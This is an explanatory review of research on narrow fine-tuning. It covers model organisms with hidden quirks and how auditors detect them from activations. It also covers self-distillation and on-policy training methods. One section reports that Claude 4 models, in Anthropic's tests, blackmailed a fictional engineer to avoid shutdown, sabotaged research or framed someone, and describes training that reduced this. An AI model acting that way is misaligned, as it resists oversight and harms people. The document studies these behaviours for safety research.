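Safety researchers deliberately use narrow fine-tuning to make model organisms, which are models with a known unwanted trait that others can study or try to detect. If the training also damages the model in other ways, the results may not apply to ordinary models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, tested three public collections of these models for such damage:

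- Open Character Training, whose models play characters such as a poetic or a loving assistant.
- AuditBench, whose models have hidden habits such as flattery or deferring to users.
- Emergent misalignment models trained on narrow harmful data.

Most of the models kept their scores on MMLU but became worse at following instructions and predicting ordinary web text. Nearly all of them also scored lower on preference coherence, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model's choices between outcomes fit a consistent ranking. Arcadia Alignment had first checked that more capable ordinary models generally score higher on this measure.

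Qwen3-14B writes its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. One AuditBench model built on it had particular trouble with this, and used the block correctly in 56% of responses, down from 100%. In some failures it filled the block with stray Chinese or Russian words, and in others it left out the markers.

Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material without reason. Their training documents described a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, and its fictional developer. These names appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, which would be about 6% of all completions.

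Commenters disputed how much of this was damage. A developer of AuditBench explained that the team had relied on Llama models for its main results and had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a new chat template with no thinking markers. This training probably explains the fall to 56%. It also illustrates how a model can learn from what its examples leave out, since these contained no reasoning and the model partly stopped producing it. Another commenter had seen the same kind of training badly damage the reasoning of Qwen3-32B.

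Another commenter questioned the metrics, arguing that predicting web text is a doubtful test of a model trained to chat, that the falls in MMLU were very small, and that nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic or humorous to follow instructions exactly. In this commenter's view, most of the models are about as good at being assistants as before, but their intended quirks are more noticeable than is ideal for testing detection methods. The commenter did think the loss of preference coherence might be real.

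The objections do not explain the repeated training material. An independent team reported in the comments that many other public model organisms also leak their training data. But the PRISM-4 passages came from documents written to resemble web pages, so they are not evidence about copying example responses specifically. The Open Character Training models also lost preference coherence, even though they learned largely from conversations they had with themselves under a prompt, so text by another author cannot be the only cause.

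### Readable traces of narrow training

Narrow training also leaves traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts, recorded the activations for the first five tokens and averaged the difference. This difference revealed the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

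When the researchers added the difference back while the model wrote, its output resembled the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began writing about a method for baking cakes. The researchers then gave this information to GPT-5, which could also ask each model five questions. GPT-5 identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the model organisms. Without the information, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

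Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by making mentions of cakes slightly more likely whatever the prompt. To test this, they removed the change in activations along the revealing direction. The models then got worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the shift hurt predictions outside the training subject.

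Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which suggests that the narrowness of the data is responsible. Adding one unrelated web text for every ten training documents also weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. However, mixing in web text also made the models, especially a small Llama model, learn the intended false facts less well.

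Mixing turned out to be a less dependable remedy in a larger comparison. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks. The models believed false facts about baking, favoured Italian food or brought up submarines in military conversations. The group used seven training methods:

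- SFT on example responses, with and without unrelated data.
- SFT on documents, with and without unrelated data.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with and without unrelated data.
- DPO with the quirk built into the data of the model's original preference training.

They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations. Success varied greatly with the training method, and which methods made the quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk and the model. In eight comparisons using one detection technique, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Quirks built into the original training were usually among the hardest to find.

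The group also used these models as teachers, fine-tuning new models from the other family on their responses. The same technique found the quirk in 16.3% of attempts with these students, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. The students had learned entirely from another model's text, so off-model data does not have to leave an obvious trace. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the trace is fainter because the teacher expresses the quirk within otherwise ordinary responses, while the original training data was stylistically unnatural throughout. The study did not test whether the students kept their other abilities or a coherent character, so the fainter trace may mean only that the change is better hidden.

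### Claude's reasons for good conduct

The strongest evidence against keeping a model close to its natural behaviour comes from a case where that behaviour was bad. In tests by Anthropic, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to fix this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates.

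To reduce misalignment, the researchers had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did nothing wrong, and trained on them. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

They then added instructions to the prompt while collecting the responses, and removed those instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The actions in the resulting examples were no better than before, but the responses contained much more reasoning about ethics. Training on these responses reduced misalignment to about 3%.

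In a third dataset, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and behave. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
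| Good conduct, no added instructions | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice without the final rewriting | | 19% |

Training on the advice data without the final rewriting was barely better than no training. Improving the users' questions as well made little difference.

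Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on advice data that it had written itself, though the extra instructions and the rewriting made the data off-policy. The experiment does not test whether answers written by another company's model, or by people, would have worked as well.

It does show that curated responses can work better than what Kutasov and colleagues call "generic on-policy responses". The projection difference may explain why. Even after filtering, the model's own responses probably differed little from its usual ones in the traits that mattered, so training on them would have changed the model little. The rewritten answers differed more, and in a direction the developer had chosen.

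Training on situations close to the test also improved test scores more than it improved behaviour elsewhere. A model trained on the advice data did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the artificial dilemmas, including one trained on the larger set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

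The researchers think this happens because reasons generalise better than actions. The data supports this, though the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too. The examples had no hidden thinking, so all the reasoning was in the text that users see. The results come from the company's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have little systematic evidence about larger models.

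### Documents and chat as teaching material

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents taught Claude about its own constitution better than training it to imitate answers. They wrote documents about the constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, then turned each one into a chat by inventing a user question and using a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and hallucinated less about it, but did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

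The researchers suggest that a model usually learns facts from documents, whereas chat training mostly teaches it how to use them. Training on a chat answer full of new information could therefore also teach the assistant to make things up, which is the same concern as in the knowledge-mismatch argument.

Training on documents changed the model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. A large set of documents about the constitution, including many stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later RL. But the model did not fully adopt the character. It answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed, and the researchers found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5.

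## Ways to learn from examples while staying close to the model's own outputs

The model itself wrote the advice data that improved Claude's conduct, following instructions that the researchers later removed. Similar methods can teach skills and facts by keeping the content of an external example but training the model on something closer to what it would have written itself. Some rewrite the data before training, some change the loss, and others have the model write the training text as it learns.

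### Rewriting and selecting demonstrations

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao and colleagues replace as many of the dataset's solutions as they can with the model's own:

1. Sample ten solutions to each problem from the model. If any are correct, keep one at random.
2. If none are, show the model the dataset's solution, ask it to solve the problem in its own way, and sample ten more.
3. If those fail too, keep the dataset's solution.

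For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the three steps supplied 28,752, 11,620 and 7,634 training examples. The model's average score on five mathematics tests was 21.7% before SFT, 23.2% after SFT on the original solutions, and 30.3% after SFT on the new set. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding averages were 15.4%, 11.4% and 19.1%.

The method needs an automatic way to check answers. It also required about 670,000 generated solutions, ten for every problem and ten more for each of the 19,254 that Qwen could not solve alone. The solutions written with help were only slightly more natural for Qwen than the originals, with an average log-probability of −259 compared with −281. The study did not test whether the models kept their other abilities.

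Selecting demonstrations takes less compute because the student only has to score them. GRAPE, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe briefly, collects responses from several models and trains the student on those it assigns the highest probability. The hardest problems stay in the dataset because GRAPE chooses among answers to the same problem. But even the most probable candidate may be far from anything the student would write.

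Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, start from the expert's solution and move it towards the model in small steps. Their target is the model's own distribution p, restricted to responses that are equivalent to the expert's, such as those that reach the same answer:

$$p_C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z} \text{ for equivalent responses, and } 0 \text{ for all others}$$

Z is the total probability the model gives to equivalent responses. The same operation removed the wrong answer D in the earlier four-answer example. The result is again the acceptable distribution closest to the model, at a distance of −ln Z.

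If the model often succeeds, a developer can sample from this distribution by discarding the failures. When it rarely does, Karan and colleagues use a Markov chain method that builds a response block by block. With the expert's solution in its prompt, the model writes a block. The program then cuts the text at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts the new version with probability

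$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})} \cdot \frac{\kappa(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{\kappa(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right\}$$

The first ratio compares how probable the two versions are when the model cannot see the expert's solution. The second corrects for the model proposing some versions more often than others when it can see the solution (κ is the probability of a proposal). If the two proposals are equally likely, the program always accepts a more probable version and accepts one that is a fifth as probable 20% of the time. The group proves that, under ideal conditions, no step moves the distribution of responses further from the model.

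The program makes ten such attempts per block. If the paper's setting of 32 is the block length in tokens, then by its formula, one training answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 270,000 tokens. A developer does this once, before ordinary SFT.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Older" is the average score on five tests of other abilities. "Simple rewrites" are answers the model wrote while seeing the expert's solution, without the accept-or-reject steps.

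| Training | Chemistry | Older | Medicine | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT on expert text | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| SFT on simple rewrites | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 |
| SFT on sampled text | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

Sampling clearly helped in chemistry. In medicine, simple rewrites preserved nearly as much of the model's original performance with far less computation, though every method left the model at least eight points below its starting average. In mathematics, SFT on expert solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score on hard problems from 31.5% to 24.3%, while SFT on sampled text raised it to 49.5%, compared with 45.7% for GRPO.

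The benefit depends on matching the text to the model being trained. Qwen did much worse when trained on text sampled for Olmo, another open model, than with any of the other methods.

*Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Hinted Decoding, which generates text by combining two copies of the model. Only one copy is given the reference answer. When that copy is confident about the next token, it largely determines the choice. When it is unsure, often because the options differ only in style, the other copy has more influence. Mixing the two copies in fixed proportions worked much less well.

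The group applied this only to problems the model had failed on its own. The dataset's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Before | SFT on original solutions | SFT with Hinted Decoding | GPU-hours for the two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.5 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 33 and 140 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.6 | 39.4 | 44.6 | 33 and 425 |

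The second model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, yet training on more of DeepSeek-R1's solutions made it worse, so a teacher's examples can do harm even when the student has already learned from that teacher. The evidence that Hinted Decoding protects other abilities is weaker. Qwen's score on general reasoning tests fell from 61.8% to 59.9% after ordinary SFT and to 60.3% after training on the Hinted Decoding data.

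### Weighting tokens by how well they fit

Changing the loss takes much less compute because the model does not have to generate anything. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by p, the model's current probability for that token. This changes the upward push on the token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p). A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.99, and tokens with a probability of 0.5 get the strongest push.

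A low probability does not always mean that a token is foreign to the model, however. At the start of a story, hundreds of words may be plausible and each will have a low probability. In-Distribution Finetuning (IDFT), which Zhang and colleagues also introduce, allows for this by comparing the token's log-probability with the model's entropy H at that position, meaning the surprise the model would expect from its own choice:

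$$\varphi = \ln p + H, \qquad \text{weight} = p^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\varphi}$$

φ averages zero over text sampled from the model. Over text from another source, its average is the negative of the KL divergence between that source and the model, so the average is below zero.

Suppose the model gives a demonstrated token a probability of 0.01. If H is 5 nats, the probability is spread over many tokens. In that case, φ is 0.39 and the weight is 0.045. If H is 0.5 nats, most of the probability is on a different token. Then φ is −4.1 and the weight is practically zero. DFT would give the token a weight of 0.01 in both cases.

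The group argues that ordinary SFT needs this correction because its gradient grows without bound as p approaches zero. That is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to a token's score never exceeds 1 in size. The group's results support IDFT better than this argument does. When the group trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method, IDFT did better in mathematics than ordinary SFT, DFT and a weighting based on entropy alone.

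Reweighting did not stop ordinary fine-tuning data from making models worse if they had already been through instruction or reasoning training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.5% on the competition problems before training, 30.1% after ordinary SFT, 30.2% with DFT and 31.0% with the entropy weighting. The group did not report IDFT alone on this model. With Hinted Decoding data, the model scored 36.2% using IDFT and 36.6% using the ordinary loss. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (ICML 2026) concludes that no change to the loss fully prevents forgetting when the data is far from the model's distribution.

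Xie and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which is that these weights also shrink when a token is improbable because it carries something the model hasn't learned yet. The table shows average scores on mathematics or medical tests for models trained with three losses.

| Model and training data | Ordinary SFT | Weighted by probability | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 23.9 | 37.3 | 39.5 |
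| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 47.4 | 38.6 | 47.7 |

In the first two rows, the model and the kind of task are the same, but weighting by probability helped with one dataset and hurt with the other. So whether to trust improbable tokens depends on the demonstrations as well as the model.

The last column is Xie and colleagues' own method. They show that a weight w is equivalent to training towards a mixture of the demonstrated token, with share w, and the model's current distribution, with share 1 − w. The model learns nothing from the second part because it already matches it. Their method replaces that part with probabilities that combine the model's with those of a teacher, usually an instruction-trained version of the same model. The model can then still learn something useful when the demonstrated token is improbable, provided that the developer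 has such a teacher.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. The student answers a prompt, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer. Training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

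where y_{<t} is the student's text before position t. Like DAgger, the method gathers guidance on situations that the student gets itself into. It also gives feedback on every token, whereas RL often gives one score for a whole answer. *Pass the Baton* (2026) describes it as a standard part of training after pretraining.

*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The student's accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems rose from 43.6% to 48.2%.

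The developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often do not provide. The two models should also divide text into tokens in the same way. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that writes the marker for the start of its reasoning as three tokens, while the teacher divides it differently. The teacher then gives the student's tokens a low probability even though the text is the same.

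### Self-distillation fine-tuning

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs no separate teacher. A language model can often follow an example in its prompt without any training, so SDFT uses the model with a demonstration in its prompt to teach the same model without the demonstration.

The teacher's prompt contains the question, the demonstration and a request to answer in its own way, including its thinking. Each training step then has four parts:

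1. The student sees only the question and writes one response.
2. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities at each position in that response. It does not write a response itself.
3. The training program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters move a small part of the way (1% to 5%) towards the student's.

For a question x and demonstration c, the objective is

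$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

This is the reverse KL. In practice, the group found that forward KL at each token worked best, though the student still generated the text. The fourth step is a compromise between a fixed teacher, which did not benefit from what the student had learned, and a teacher identical to the current student, which made training unstable.

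In the four-answer example, the demonstration was C, which the starting model gave a probability of 0.01. SFT trains the model towards always answering C, which is 4.61 nats from the starting model. Suppose the teacher, after seeing C, infers that A and B are also correct, and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.68, 0.28, 0.03 and 0.01. A student that matches these probabilities is right 99% of the time and only 0.12 nats from the starting model. If the teacher just copies C, SDFT has the same target as SFT.

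The method therefore depends on a teacher that solves the task while staying close to the model's usual behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, where a model has to choose the right call to a software tool. The model solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% as the teacher, with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contained the right call, so the teacher could have copied it, but the group read 50 of its responses and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

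The method also has an interpretation as RL. Training the student towards the teacher is equivalent, on average, to rewarding each response by

$$r(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If adding the demonstration to the model's context raises a response's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, the response receives a reward of ln(0.20/0.01) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. The demonstrations therefore supply a reward for tasks that have no scoring rule.

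In the main experiments, the starting model averaged 65.5% on six tests of older abilities. The last two columns show that average after training.

| New task | Before | After SFT | After SDFT | Older abilities, SFT | Older abilities, SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

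When one model learned the three tasks in sequence with SDFT, it largely kept each skill while learning the next. With SFT, performance on a task dropped soon after training moved to the next one.

The retention figures probably overstate SDFT's advantage. The group chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone, which can select an SFT run that has lost much of its older abilities. In the comparison by Joshi and colleagues, which took older abilities into account, the two methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use.

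Other experiments support SDFT more strongly. The group taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of questions about them with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. The teacher needed a worked answer as well as the source article; with the article alone, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%.

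SDFT also preserved a reasoning model's habit of reasoning at length when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. On medical questions, SFT reduced the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

To test whether the student had to write the training text itself, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained it on responses sampled from the teacher. On tool use, this worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but not as well as SDFT. Using the teacher's responses therefore accounts for part of SDFT's gain over SFT, and training on the student's own text adds more.

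SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also requires a model that can learn well from its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while the 7B and 14B models did better by four and seven points. Students sometimes picked up phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though they had been given no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

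In mathematics, the demonstration may matter less than this account suggests. In *Shuffled OPSD*, Zheng and Dou (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to an unrelated problem. Across three sizes of Qwen3, average accuracy on competition problems stayed within 0.55 percentage points of the result with the matching solution. Both versions improved on the starting model by about 2 to 3.5 points.

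The teacher used thinking mode and the student used non-thinking mode, so some of the gain may have come from that difference. The result also may not apply to tool use or new facts, where the demonstration contains information that an unrelated example can't supply. Still, the result means that better scores after self-distillation don't prove the student learned what the demonstrations contained.

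### Poor guidance on the student's text

When the training text comes from the student, the teacher has to continue text that it would not have written, which can make it less accurate. *O$^2$PD* (2026) tested this on MATH-500 with a student that solved 73.8% of the problems and a teacher that solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy at finishing the student's partial answers fell as those partial answers grew longer. According to *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the decline is steep when the student's answer is incorrect.

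*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher can give the student a mixed signal after the student makes a mistake. If the student has written "350 + 68" for 17 × 24, the teacher may put some of its probability on continuing to 418 and some on going back to fix the 350. The probability on 418 rewards the student for staying consistent with its error.

In *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a much larger decline for a teacher that is given the correct solution. They used Qwen3-4B and SimpleMath, a set of decimal arithmetic problems with a prescribed layout. The teacher predicted the next token of the reference solution correctly 80.4% of the time when the preceding text came from the reference, but only 6.5% of the time when it came from the student. This comparison exaggerates the problem because a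 prediction counts as wrong unless it matches the reference token at the same position, even though that token may make no sense after the student's different text.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang and colleagues tested the consequences directly by training Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, while the student's probabilities kept moving closer to the teacher's. Training on the reference solutions did not help either, and lowered accuracy by 11.7 points in one run.

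If gains and losses were equally likely, eight losses out of eight would have a two-sided probability of 0.0078. But the configurations shared a student and training problems, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than this probability implies. Many of the scores also came from a test of only 30 problems, on which the unchanged student scored between 40.0% and 46.7%. The study supports caution about training mainly on failures, but it doesn't reliably estimate the harm.

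Developers have several possible remedies. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes using the whole answer when the student succeeds but only the opening when it fails. In other methods, the teacher rewrites the student's text or takes turns writing with the student. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses RL to train the teacher to finish the student's partial answers correctly before distillation begins. All of these remedies are more complicated than the original method, and most make the training text less purely the student's own.

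### Confidence that depends on seeing the answer

A teacher model with the solution in its prompt can also train the student to stop checking its work. Kim and colleagues had already made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worse through SFT on answers written with a hint, and they found that self-distillation on the student's own text had the same problem. When the teacher's prompt included the full solution, the model's AIME24 score fell by about 40%, whereas training with GRPO instead raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

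A less informative hint changed the model's behaviour less. When the hint contained only a solution's final write-up, without the reasoning behind it, the model used an average of 12,036 tokens and 159.8 words expressing doubt, close to its behaviour with no hint. Self-distillation from this less informed teacher also did less damage, though the student still scored lower on AIME24 than before training.

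This may explain why SDFT worked so well for Olmo on medical questions, where the demonstrations were short answers with no reasoning to imitate. Results also depend on the subject. In chemistry, self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that confident shortcuts work when test problems resemble a narrow range of training tasks, but that unfamiliar problems require a model to detect its own errors.

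Self-distillation does not always damage mathematical reasoning. In Zheng and Dou's experiments, the version with matching solutions raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 60.7% to 63.1%. They trained for only 50 steps, limited each student response to 1,024 tokens and capped the loss on individual tokens. Any of these choices might have preserved the model's tendency to check its work.

### A student with no successes to learn from

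A model that almost never succeeds has few good outputs of its own to learn from. Filtering its samples leaves almost no training data. GRPO provides no training signal from a group of answers that all fail. Self-distillation still gives feedback, but on text that may have little to do with a correct solution.

The table compares Yang and colleagues' anchoring method, which adds a small amount of SFT to self-distillation, with the alternatives. Before training, Qwen3-4B got 3.8% of the SimpleMath problems right, partly because it did not know the required layout. AIME24 measures an ability the model had before this training.

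| Training | SimpleMath | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 72.9 |
| Self-distillation | 23.2 | 71.3 |
| SFT | 56.4 | 38.3 |
| GRPO | 55.2 | 61.3 |
| Self-distillation with SFT | 62.4 | 68.0 |

Self-distillation preserved the older ability, but the student learned less than half as much as it did with SFT. The combined method gives the SFT part more weight when the student's answers are far from the reference and less as they improve. It computes the SFT part on the reference text, separately from the student's text. Training the student instead to produce reference tokens after its own, different text reduced its AIME24 score to 3.3%.

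The combined method's lead over SFT on SimpleMath was less consistent than its advantage in retention. At 4 billion parameters, the whole six-point lead came from multiplication, and at 1.7 billion, SFT scored slightly higher. GRPO's score also shows that RL can still work with a low success rate, as long as some attempts succeed.

No method can teach such a task without moving the model far from its starting point. The nearest acceptable distribution is −ln Z away, where Z is the chance that the starting model already responds acceptably. Qwen3-4B solved only 0.4% of the division problems, so a version that always solved them would be at least −ln 0.004 = 5.5 nats away on average. A method that keeps the model close to its starting point therefore also keeps it from learning the task. SDFT has the same limit when the change in behaviour is large. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult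 to use SDFT to turn a model that answered directly into one that reasoned at length.

The model may need external information without needing the expert's wording. After Karan and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sampled text, it solved some chemistry problems it had never solved before, in up to 67% of attempts. The solutions it learned from were mostly in its own words, but their content came from GPT-5. This works only if the model can follow the expert's solution. In *Mind the Gap*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not do so for 7,634 problems, about 16% of the total, which left only the original demonstrations to train on for those problems.
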